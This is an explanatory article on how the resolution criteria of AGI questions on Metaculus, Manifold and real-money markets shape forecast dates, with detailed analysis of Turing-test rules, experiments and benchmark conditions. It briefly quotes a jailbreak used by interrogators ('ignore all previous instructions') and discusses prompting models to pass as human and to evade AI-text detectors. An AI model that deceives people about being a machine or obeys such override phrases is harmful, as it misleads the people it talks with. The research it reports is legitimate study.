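# How the resolution criteria of AGI questions on forecasting platforms shape the forecast dates

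## What a platform AGI question asks and how it produces a date

Forecasting platforms are websites where people make numerical predictions about future events and later learn how accurate they were. Several host questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for an AI system that can handle about as wide a range of mental tasks as a person. On Metaculus, volunteers submit probabilities and earn scores. Manifold runs prediction markets with play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket run them with real money. News articles often quote the resulting dates and odds, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the platform's question on when AGI will arrive as one of its most cited.

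The term "AGI" is too vague for a platform to score forecasts against, so each question has its own written resolution criteria. Strictly, a forecast on the question predicts when those criteria will be met. Both the criteria and the forecast dates vary considerably between questions.

### The parts of a question

People quote a question's title, but the platform settles the question using the resolution criteria, the written conditions below the title. Many questions add fine print that defines terms and covers awkward cases. There is usually a background section too, but it isn't binding. Under Metaculus's rules, the criteria prevail wherever the two conflict. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract because forecasters accept them as the basis of their scores when they take part.

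A question also needs a resolver, the person, committee, company or vote that decides whether events have met the criteria. On Metaculus, only administrators can enter a result, although the criteria may name a panel to make the judgement. Administrators can declare a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question can't be resolved as written. Nobody receives a score in either case.

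Each question also has an opening date, a closing date, when it stops taking forecasts, and a date on which the platform expects to resolve it. For distant events, the expected resolution date is little more than a placeholder. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020, and in February 2025 its page listed 24 December 2199 as both the closing date and the scheduled resolution date.

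### What the title leaves out

That question, number 5121 on Metaculus, is called the strong AGI question to distinguish it from an easier one about "weakly general" AI. Its full title is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" Someone who reads only the title will rely on their own idea of what a general AI system is.

The criteria replace that notion with four conditions, which Manifold reproduces in a market that mirrors the question. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation test in which the judges try to expose the machine and the human participants try to prove that they are human. It must control a robot that assembles a detailed model car, a task the question's title doesn't suggest. It must also reach specified scores on an exam covering many academic subjects and on a set of programming problems.

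A single system has to do all of this, so four specialised programs behind a common menu would not qualify. The text calls this system "unified", meaning, for example, that it could explain its reasoning on an exam question or identify objects while it builds the car.

The standard of proof is looser than the list of tasks might suggest. The system must "reliably" pass the Turing test, but the same paragraph says a single demonstration, or a sufficiently similar one, is enough. A single demonstration is also enough for the car task.

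Although the title includes the word "tested", the criteria do not require a test. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration of all four abilities, a confident and credible statement by the developers that an existing system could meet the conditions, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts. Whichever comes first is enough, so the platform could record the arrival of the first general AI system without anyone having given a robot the box of parts.

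The question's criteria have also changed, making the test slightly easier, while its title and number have stayed the same. For the exam, a copy from 15 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires only a 90% average. Manifold's mirror market, which is supposed to resolve by the same criteria as the original, still lists an additional requirement of at least 75% on every subject.

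On real-money prediction markets, a question's title can be further from its resolution criteria. Solflare, a third-party site, lists a Kalshi contract as *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, but the contract pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI.

### From many forecasts to one date

For a yes-or-no question, a Metaculus forecaster enters a probability. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a question of this kind, with a fixed deadline. For a "when" question, the forecaster spreads 100% of the probability over a range of dates. The forecaster can build this curve from up to five bell-shaped pieces and adjust the weight of each.

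Metaculus then combines the forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. In a yes-or-no example from the platform's guide, three people answer 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is the middle value, 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the prediction falls to 50%, halfway between the two who remain. For dates, the platform merges the individual curves into one weighted curve. It excludes bots' forecasts by default and hides the result for a while after a question opens so that the earliest answers do not anchor the rest.

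Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight than older ones. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√n. The strong AGI question has had about 1,900 forecasters. If all their forecasts were still standing, the newest 200 would carry roughly nine-tenths of the total weight. The published date therefore depends mostly on recent forecasts, and the forecaster count beside it overstates how many people have much influence on it.

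Metaculus uses the combined curve to find the community median, which is the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that the question will have resolved. The quartiles are the dates at which that chance reaches 25% and 75%. On 26 October 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 8 November 2030 for the strong AGI question, with quartiles at 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The forecast therefore gave only a 50% chance that the question would resolve within the eight and a half years between the quartiles, and a 25% chance that it would still be open after October 2036. At the top of the question's page, where a hurried reader would look for an answer, Metaculus showed a single date as the "current estimate". By 6 December 2026 that date was 15 April 2030, nearly seven months earlier than the October median.

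In February 2025 the crowd put 1.7% of its probability on dates after 25 December 2199, the end of the question's scale. Forecasters who think the criteria will never be met also have to put their probability there. A share that small barely changes the median, but it could make the average much later.

That difference matters when comparing platforms, because Manifold's headline is an average. Manifold's *AGI When?* lets traders bet on individual years, multiplies each year by its probability and displays the sum as the "expected" year. In an undated comment, a trader pointed out that the headline showed 2031 although the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 already added up to 62%, which would put the median in 2029 or earlier. Both figures were correct, because AGI forecasts tend to have a long tail of late dates that pulls the average past the median. Manifold's average is also capped, because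 traders treat the final option, 2049, as "2049 or later", so a forecast of 2150 counts as 2049.

On a market with real money, the price serves as the forecast. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* explains that a "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. ClearMarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* listed the contract at 12 cents in early June 2026, which corresponds to a probability of about 12%. A trader who believed the true chance was 20% could buy at that price and expect to gain 8 cents a share, and such purchases push the price up. Each contract gives a probability for only one deadline. To estimate a date, a reader needs a series of contracts with successive deadlines, like those Kalshi offers, and can then find the deadline at which the price passes 50 cents.

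Metaculus has no stakes, so it relies on scoring to keep forecasters honest. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that fails this test, in which each person's score equals the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average by answering 80%, but 0.80 by answering 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Even under a proper rule, the score, like the payout on a market, depends on the result the resolver enters, so a forecaster who wants to do well has to predict that result, even when it seems a poor guide to whether AGI exists.

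### Capability date, resolution date and the reader's AGI

A headline such as "AGI by 2030" conflates events that could happen years apart. The capability date is when an AI system could first meet the question's criteria if someone tested it. The resolution date is the one the platform records as the answer under the question's rules. Both may differ from the day a given reader would agree that AGI had arrived.

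Suppose a laboratory finishes a system in January 2029 that could meet all four conditions of the strong AGI question. The laboratory keeps the system private until September, then describes it in a paper. Outsiders argue over whether it qualifies, and the committee votes in March 2030 that it does. The capability date is January 2029, but the resolution date is September 2029, because the criteria use the first day on which a publicly available report described the system and its capabilities. Forecasters receive their scores in March 2030, but that date does not affect the answer. If the laboratory had never published, the question would have stayed open after the capability date.

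A question can also resolve before any system has the required capabilities. If developers confidently state that their system meets the conditions, and administrators believe them, the question resolves even if the system would have failed the model car test. A contract about a company's announcement can pay out even if the system has none of these capabilities.

The gap between the two dates depends on who is obliged to run a test. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) resolves to the day someone publishes a credible document reporting a pass, so a developer's assurance that its model could pass is not enough. An older wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, on whether a computer will pass a Turing test by the end of 2029, does schedule a test. Under the terms set out in Kurzweil's *A wager on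 the Turing test* (2002), the final session is in 2029, and whoever calls for an earlier one must fund it. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, need not hold more than two early sessions. A machine that was good enough to pass in 2027 might therefore not get a result until 2029. On Manifold's *AGI When?* one trader asked how anybody could know that present-day AI would not pass already, and another replied that they did not think any tests were planned.

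A reader's own idea of AGI can be stricter or looser than the criteria. The Manifold user who created *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model, unable to create truly new capabilities for itself, might still satisfy the strong AGI question. That small market resolves based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that satisfies the Metaculus question AGI. Another reader might accept a system as AGI much sooner, if it does most office work but has never controlled a robot arm.

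Gaps of this kind are common in forecasting, and forecasters use the term "resolution risk" for the chance that a question's ruling will not match the event it is about. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power. The market had a clause about his being prevented from fulfilling his duties, and the post asks whether half an hour stuck in a lift would count. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) complains that resolution criteria constantly catch out users of prediction markets and Metaculus. That is an exaggeration, but the risk is unusually large for AGI, because people disagree about what would count as AGI as well as about the evidence for it. Anyone who times a career, an investment or a law by the strong AGI question's date is relying on a test that includes assembling a model car, which may have nothing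 to do with their plans.

### The main questions side by side

Metaculus' weak AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020, question 3479), has the same general design as the strong one but easier tasks. Among the announcement contracts, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* requires such narrow wording that it does not pay out if a company describes its system as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI".

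| Question | Where to find it | What has to happen | Resolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Metaculus | One system passes a Turing test, a language test, a school mathematics exam and a video game | Metaculus administrators |
| Strong AGI | Metaculus | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, robotic assembly, an exam in many subjects and a programming benchmark | Metaculus administrators, or a vote of the author and two AI experts |
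| Long adversarial Turing test | Metaculus | An AI passes a test of at least two hours in which judges and human participants are experts on AI | Metaculus administrators |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Long Now Foundation; Barnett's question on Metaculus follows it | A computer passes a two-hour text Turing test | Three judges, chosen by a three-person committee |
| "AGI When?" | Manifold | An AI capable of passing a "high quality" adversarial Turing test exists; the criteria are still a draft | Manifold |
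| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi, as listed by Solflare | A company officially states that it has achieved AGI | Kalshi staff |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Polymarket, as listed by ClearMarket | OpenAI or its official representative announces that it has created AGI | UMA, a system in which holders of a crypto token vote on disputed results |

Two of the seven questions depend on what a company chooses to announce. The other five depend wholly or partly on a Turing test, but differ in how long the test should last, who should judge it and what counts as a pass.

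## Turing tests as a condition for AGI

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as an "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing did not specify the length of the conversation or the qualifications of the interrogator. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that imitate particular people, points out that the five minutes and 70% detection rate often quoted as his standard come from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. Forecasting question writers have had to set these conditions themselves, and a system could satisfy one writer's rules while failing another's.

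### Four sets of rules

The weak AGI question requires a system that can reliably pass the kind of test that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. No program ever won that medal, and the contest ended after 2019, when it ran without judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the 2018 finals from archived pages. Each of the four judges held four rounds, with 25 minutes in each to question one bot and one human by instant message. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver.

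The Loebner contest had no fixed standard while it ran. In the 2008 finals, judges had only five minutes for each pair of conversations. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* reports that the organisers of the first contest recruited judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with "no special expertise in computer science". The meaning of "Loebner silver" therefore depends on the year. Metaculus administrators read the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past contests had asked Winograd schemas, puzzles in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. This reading makes the weak AGI question harder than its name suggests, but it does not specify how long the test should last.

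In the strong AGI question's two-hour test, participants can send text, images and audio files, as in a messaging app, according to the wording that Longterm Wiki copied on 26 February 2026. Judges are instructed to ask "interesting and difficult questions" that favour the humans. The criteria don't specify how many judges there must be, what expertise they need or what share of them the machine must fool. They require only that Metaculus administrators consider the test "well-designed", so the experimenter will choose the pass mark, subject to the administrators' approval.

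In Matthew Barnett's question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, "long" means at least two consecutive hours, "informed" means that the judges and human participants are all experts on current AI systems and the ways they fail, and "adversarial" means that both groups do their best to make the machine lose. The test can use any medium that allows participants to use natural language. The administrators try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules. The community median on Metaculus was 10 May 2029 in a copy of the page from 17 October 2025.

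The definition of "long" is ambiguous. Read literally, it requires the machine to communicate "with judges" for two hours, which might cover eight judges who each spend 15 minutes with it. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet avoids this ambiguity. Under Kurzweil's rules, each of three judges interviews the computer and three human "foils" for two hours apiece, or eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The interviews are text only, and nobody has to tell the truth about their past. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. The committee that picks the judges also picks the foils and writes the detailed procedures.

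| | Loebner silver (weak AGI question) | Strong AGI question | Barnett's question | Kurzweil–Kapor bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 minutes a round in 2018 | Two hours | At least two consecutive hours | Two hours per interview |
| Media | Text | Text, images, audio files | Any that allow natural language | Text |
| Judges | Four in 2018; "reasonably well informed" on the administrators' reading | Told to ask hard questions and unmask the computer | Experts on AI who try to unmask it | Three, at the committee's discretion |
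| Human participants | One per round | No requirements stated | Experts on AI who try to show they are human | Three strangers to the judges, told to respond in as human a way as possible |
| Pass mark | Fool half the judges, reliably | None stated; one demonstration is enough | Half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the humans | Fool two of three judges and rank level with or above two of three humans |
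| Organiser | None since 2019 | None named | None named | Long Now Foundation |

### How hard each pass mark is

One way to compare the pass marks is to calculate how often a perfect imitator would pass. Judges cannot tell such a machine from a human, so they can only guess, and the figures below assume that they guess independently.

In the 2018 Loebner format, each of the four judges would pick an imitator they could not distinguish from a human half the time. The imitator would have an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least two judges, the number needed for the silver medal. It would miss the medal in almost a third of contests, yet the weak AGI question requires a system that passes "reliably".

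Barnett's rule is easier to satisfy. Suppose ten judges rate one AI and five human participants. A judge counts in the AI's favour if they rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants, which here means one person. The AI needs five such judges, so it could pass even if the other five all ranked it last and no judge ranked it first.

The rule also works if each judge names only one suspect. If five judges correctly accuse the AI and five accuse a person, the AI passes, even though the judges identified it three times as often as they would have by guessing at random among six candidates. A perfect imitator would pass this version more than 99% of the time.

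Barnett's criteria let the organiser choose the number of human participants, which strongly affects the AI's chance of passing. With one human, at least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than that person, so a perfect imitator facing ten judges would pass only 62% of the time. Inviting five people instead would make a pass more likely.

The Kurzweil–Kapor bet has a stricter, two-part rule. At least two of the three judges must declare the computer human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the medians of at least two foils. If the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 4, its median is 3, and it passes this part against foils with medians of 1, 2 and 4. A perfect imitator would pass the ranking part about 56% of the time, compared with 84% for Barnett's rule with the same three judges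 and three foils.

Each session of the bet consists of at least three such trials, but the rules do not specify how to combine the results. The committee will have to choose a method, and its choice could determine who wins. On the ranking alone, a perfect imitator has an 18% chance if it must pass all three trials and a 92% chance if one pass is enough.

### What the experiments have found

The best-known modern result comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first released in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. After exclusions, they analysed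 1,023 games.

Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and in 36% without that persona. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 56% with the persona and 38% without it. As a check, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which scored 23%. GPT-4o, without a persona, scored 21%.

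A machine that seems exactly as human as its rival should win half the time, so a score well above 50% is odd. Jones and Bergen treat it as a stronger result than passing requires. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, regard any such score as a sign that the experimenters ran the test badly. The score shows that the interrogators were wrong about how people chat. An interrogator who learned this and reversed every choice would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 73% of games, so the model might lose its lead against interrogators who had studied it.

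The interrogators could also have used better methods. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. An expert would know these tricks, but people who said they knew a lot about language models were not consistently better at spotting them.

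Jones and Bergen then ran a longer version with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, each with a fixed length of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 alongside LLaMa. The typical conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. Jones and Bergen report that three AI systems reached a pass rate of at least 50%. Only GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did so in the five-minute games, so the third must be GPT-5, which was tested only in the longer games.

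Other experiments are smaller or less demanding. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish for ChatGPT 5.2, in a study that 36 people completed in May 2026. The judge sent a question to a person and the model, compared the two answers and voted after each pair, which gave less opportunity to follow up on a suspicion than a free conversation does. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tests spoken dialogue, which matters for the strong AGI question because participants in that question's test can send audio. In the same study, nine AI models acting as judges were worse than people at telling human speech from machine speech.

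Rahimov and colleagues tested directly how much the set-up matters. In their simple version, a participant chatted with an AI for two minutes in a single window. In the stricter version, a tester had five minutes with an AI and a person side by side, the person tried to help the tester, and both earned a bonus for a correct answer. When the AI was given a humanlike prompt, 44% of testers identified it in the simple version and 71% in the stricter one. Only 31 people took the stricter test, and the model was the very small Llama 3.2 1B, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems. The stricter version also changed several things at once. Still, Barnett's adversarial rule implies incentives like cooperation and a bonus, and Jones and Bergen offered no bonus for identifying the machine.

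Rahimov and colleagues report in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) that interrogators who could question GPT-4-Turbo for as long as they wished identified it 97% of the time. They also describe a WhatsApp test with sessions of about seven minutes, in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten attempts. Both tests used models older than GPT-4.5, so the high detection rates may reflect weaker models rather than longer sessions. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, longer conversations made interrogators significantly better at identifying LLaMa, but there was no significant effect across all systems.

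*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations to test whether software could judge them better than the original interrogators. The interrogators had been right on 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, scored 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, scored 89%. The transcripts of a "passed" Turing test therefore contained plenty of evidence for telling human from machine that the interrogators had missed. Longer dialogues were not necessarily easier to judge, though few were very long.

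### Why a short pass does not settle the long questions

Jones and Bergen's result meets the pass threshold in Barnett's rule. With one human in each game, the AI needs half the judges to choose it over the human, and GPT-4.5 got 73%. The study doesn't meet the other conditions. Even the 15-minute games were only an eighth of the required two hours, and a two-hour conversation at the same pace would have about 176 messages. The interrogators were students and paid volunteers, but Barnett requires both the judges and the human participants to be experts.

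The experiment was too short to resolve the strong AGI question, and it was also text only. The criteria allow a "sufficiently similar" demonstration, but an administrator would have to read that phrase very loosely to accept a test one-eighth of the required length. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation counts for the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, so even a flawless two-hour test run by a university would not settle it.

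The weak AGI question is the closest to having its Turing-test condition met. A 15-minute game is longer than a round of the 2008 Loebner finals and shorter than a round in 2018. Jones and Bergen's experiment differs most clearly from the administrators' reading of the condition in that its judges did not have to know anything about AI. If somebody repeated the experiment with 25-minute games and well-informed judges, and GPT-5 still won half its games, it would be hard to deny that GPT-5 had met the condition.

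Extra time might matter because it lets a judge follow up a weakness. According to the LessWrong post on the Loebner Prize, once a judge finds something the bot does badly, every later question can target it. The bot also has to keep its persona consistent. It can do this with an invented job and home town for eight messages, but over two hours a judge can return to them repeatedly and ask for details that should fit together.

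Forecasters reacted differently to the five-minute result. On Manifold, one trader acknowledged that the criteria require at least two hours but considered the experiment strong evidence that AI could pass the full test, or very soon would. Another had tried the online version and was unimpressed by the other participants. Kurzweil has been cautious about early claims. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines for passing a Turing test in 2014, he published a transcript to show its weaknesses. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

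### When a model's manner exposes it

A machine can fail a Turing test because it is too capable. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, gave the example of asking for the population of Norway. An exact answer sounds like a machine, and the more human answer, "no idea", is useless. Jones and Bergen similarly found that interrogators who based their choice on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. Fast replies can also reveal a machine, so the researchers delayed the AI systems' messages. A machine can also give itself away by refusing a request or by honestly answering the question "Are you an AI?"

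None of these habits makes a system less useful at work. A model might write software and run an accounts department but fail every adversarial Turing test, because its developers had no reason to make it slow, forgetful and dishonest. The questions' dates would then fall well after the arrival of economically important AI. One Manifold trader predicted that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, and that Kurzweil would therefore lose the bet on a technicality.

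The experiments are evidence against the trader's prediction. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when Jones and Bergen gave it a page of instructions, without training it to lie. "It's relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans," Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. An organiser can also remove some of the giveaways. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a post whose author could not find a detailed protocol, suggests holding back all answers for a fixed time and having a separate AI even out their style. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post as AI-written, but the measures it suggests are ordinary experimental controls.

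It is less clear that a prompt would be enough to fool experts. The persona that fooled people also fooled Claude Opus 4.6, whose accuracy dropped from 96% to 59%, but GPTZero's accuracy barely changed, so the text still contained statistical traces of machine writing. Whether these traces matter depends on whether judges may use software. The bet does not allow it, because judges must be "Humans", defined as people whose intelligence has no help from a machine, including an external computer. Barnett's question and the strong AGI question contain no such rule. If administrators accepted a test in which judges ran the transcripts through a detector, a system would have to evade the detector as well as fool the judge, and the date could be years later for reasons unrelated to general intelligence.

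The trader who expected Kurzweil to lose on a technicality still defended the test's bias against machines as deliberate. In the trader's view, Turing made the test harder than intelligence alone requires so that a pass would leave no room for doubt, and Kapor's side of the bet rests on the difficulty of exact imitation. This is a good defence of the test as proof but a weak defence of its use in a forecast, because if a system can fail by answering too quickly, it may first pass long after it can do the work that readers care about.

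### Conversation and long work

The opposite complaint is that a system could pass the test too early. A system can chat convincingly without being able to carry out a project over several weeks, recover from its own mistakes or keep accounts in order. Jones and Bergen's interrogators hardly looked for such abilities and mostly judged style and the flow of the conversation. Jones and Bergen themselves question how well the test measures intelligence. Even a system that could do the work might have little economic effect if it cost too much or the law restricted it.

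Defenders reply that a better test would cover more abilities. According to Manifold's description of the high-quality test, a machine would need wide knowledge, common sense and the ability to reason at least as well as people do. Rahimov and colleagues would let judges ask for a website or a presentation during the test, and would use experts as the human participants. The strong AGI question lets participants exchange files, so a judge could send a chart and ask for an analysis. That question also has three other conditions, so its resolution does not depend on conversation alone.

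This reply works best for tests that nobody has run yet. A two-hour session with experts could rule out a system that is merely charming, but it could not include a task that takes a week. The judges also have a reason to avoid work tasks, because they are trying to tell a machine from a person, and an excellent piece of analysis is no longer good evidence of either. They would do better with a nonsense phrase or a jailbreak. Making the test more adversarial therefore shifts it away from measuring useful ability and towards detecting machine habits.

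### Who would pay for a two-hour test

The labour would not cost much. One trial under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules takes 24 hours of judges' time and 18 hours of the foils' time, so the minimum session of three trials takes 126 hours. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour for experts, that is about $25,000. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games took more time, about 198 hours, but the participants earned far less.

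Researchers have a statistical reason to prefer short games. Jones and Bergen got 396 games out of 198 hours, which would have allowed only about 50 two-hour games. The margin of error on a win rate is about 14 percentage points with 50 games and 5 with 396. An academic who wants a firm, publishable result will choose the shorter format, even though one good demonstration is enough to resolve a forecasting question.

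AI companies could easily afford the test and have the best systems, but a pass would be awkward publicity. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego, and his co-author Bergen warned of bots that persuade people to hand over their social security numbers. Hager and colleagues cite rules in the European Union's AI Act on telling people when they are dealing with a machine. A company that showed its product could pass as human for two hours against experts would advertise a skill that regulators want it to restrain. In *Is weakly general AI already possible*, a discussion from the GPT-4 period, one participant suggested that even then the main uncertainty was when a laboratory would find it worthwhile to build a qualifying system.

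The two bettors have little reason to hurry either. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kurzweil would have to raise the money for an early session, while waiting costs him nothing and would let him enter a better machine. On 30 October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's question about the bet gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. One of the men could also concede, which a Manifold trader considered the most likely way for any of these questions to resolve.

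The lack of an organiser matters most for Barnett's question, which could stay open for years only because nobody has arranged for a panel of AI experts to test a qualifying system for two hours. The strong AGI question can resolve without a test, and the bet has one scheduled for 2029.

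## Exams, benchmarks and a video game as conditions

Both AGI questions on Metaculus combine the Turing test with conditions that sound more objective. The weak AGI question adds a language test, a school mathematics exam and a video game. Besides the model car, the strong one adds a knowledge exam and a programming test. No AI system met any of these five conditions when the question writers chose them. By late 2026 AI had passed the exams, and the only condition clearly still unmet was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984.

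| Condition | What it measures | Threshold | AI when the test was new | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (weak) | Common sense in reading a sentence | 90% | About 79% | Passed in 2023 |
| SAT mathematics (weak) | School mathematics, read from images of the pages | 75th percentile | Could not read and solve the pages | Far beyond the threshold |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* (weak) | Learning a game from the screen | All 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Specialised programs needed far more play | No recognised pass |
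| MMLU (strong) | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 90% on average | About 44% | Passed in 2023 |
| APPS (strong) | Writing short programs | 90% of interview-level problems at the first attempt | Under 1% | Probably within reach, but laboratories rarely report it |

### The exams

Winogrande is a collection of about 44,000 sentences, each with a blank and two candidates to fill it. To fill the blank in "Sara gave Mia the torch because ___ was afraid of the dark", the reader has to know that people give torches to those who need light. Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 94%. Under the criteria, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), any comparable set on which people score at least 90% also counts. The criteria specify a "robust" version of the older Winograd puzzles because programs can solve many of the originals from word associations alone.

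That distinction is easy to miss. In March 2026, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick shared a list that credited OpenAI's GPT-3 with passing the Winograd condition, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). GPT-3 scored nearly 90% on the original puzzles in 2020 but only 78% on Winogrande. GPT-4 also fell short on Winogrande in 2023, with 87.5%. Later that year, Google reported 90.9% for its PaLM 2 model.

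The mathematics condition uses the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The system must match the 75th percentile of that year's students, which meant a score of 600 out of 800 in 2016, while working from pictures of the pages. The criteria describe all the weak question's tasks as easy for "a typical college-educated human", although three-quarters of test-takers score below this threshold. GPT-4 scored 700 in 2023. In July 2026, several AI systems earned perfect marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a far harder contest for school pupils, according to the AI progress blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

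The strong question's knowledge exam is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school history to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. Forecasters at Hypermind, a prediction company, had forecast the best score as of 30 June 2022, but the result, 67.5%, was well above their intervals, according to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*. In the follow-up, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the community median for one result was 86.6%, much closer to the actual 86.4%, which GPT-4 scored. Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90% in December 2023, but it needed 32 sampled answers to each question.

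APPS tests whether a system can turn a written problem into a working program. It has introductory, interview and competition levels, and the strong question uses the 3,000 test problems at interview level. Under "strict accuracy", a program counts only if it passes every hidden check for its problem. "Top-1" means the system submits one program per problem, whereas a top-k score takes the best of several. To meet the condition, the system has to solve 2,700 of the 3,000 problems at the first attempt. The best models in the 2021 paper that introduced APPS solved fewer than 1% at this level.

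Leading laboratories now compete on harder programming tests, so a current APPS score is difficult to find. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the September 2026 model as state-of-the-art in software engineering and leads with results on newer benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 4.0. A model at that level can probably write the short programs that APPS asks for. It is less certain to score 90%, because the score also depends on the quality of the hidden checks. If faulty checks rejected correct programs on more than a tenth of the interview problems, a model that solved every problem would still score below 90% on them.

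### Why the game has outlasted the exams

In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player guides an explorer through the rooms of an underground pyramid. To earn the first points, the explorer has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key. A mistimed jump is fatal. The game is very hard for a program that learns by trial and error, because random movements almost never reach the key and the program gets no signal that it is getting closer. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program scored zero in this game.

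Specialised programs had improved greatly at Montezuma's Revenge by the time the weak AGI question opened in January 2020. One that OpenAI built in 2018 occasionally visited all 24 rooms, but only after training on billions of frames. The question's criteria allow 100 hours of play, which is only 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. Two months after the question opened, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari collection, again after an enormous amount of practice. Agent57 also could not have taken the SAT, and the weak question requires a single system to meet every condition.

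General-purpose models, by contrast, can already describe what keys and ladders are for but have struggled to move the explorer. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on seven Atari games with rare rewards, using a minimal prompt that listed the available actions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the model correctly identified the need to fetch the key but consistently failed to carry out the plan.

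In a smaller trial, described in *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, whybyfire built a simplified game of the same kind for Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a computer through its screen. Operator recognised the hazards and worked out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool, but got stuck on a ladder. It could not see that it was climbing, so it kept abandoning the attempt. Once told to keep pressing "up", it finished the game in 32 seconds. whybyfire concluded that AI had satisfied the condition's original intention, since only eyesight and motor control were missing. That is too generous, because the criteria call for play from "just visual inputs and standard controls", which makes seeing the explorer and steering it part of the task. Operator had also needed whybyfire's advice.

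Results from 2026 suggest that the obstacle has shrunk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence. In September, GPT-6 Astra won *NetHack*, a dungeon game known for being unforgiving, on its third attempt. Kenny (2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*) had expected to spend a long time building the software that connects a model to the game, but Astra built its own.

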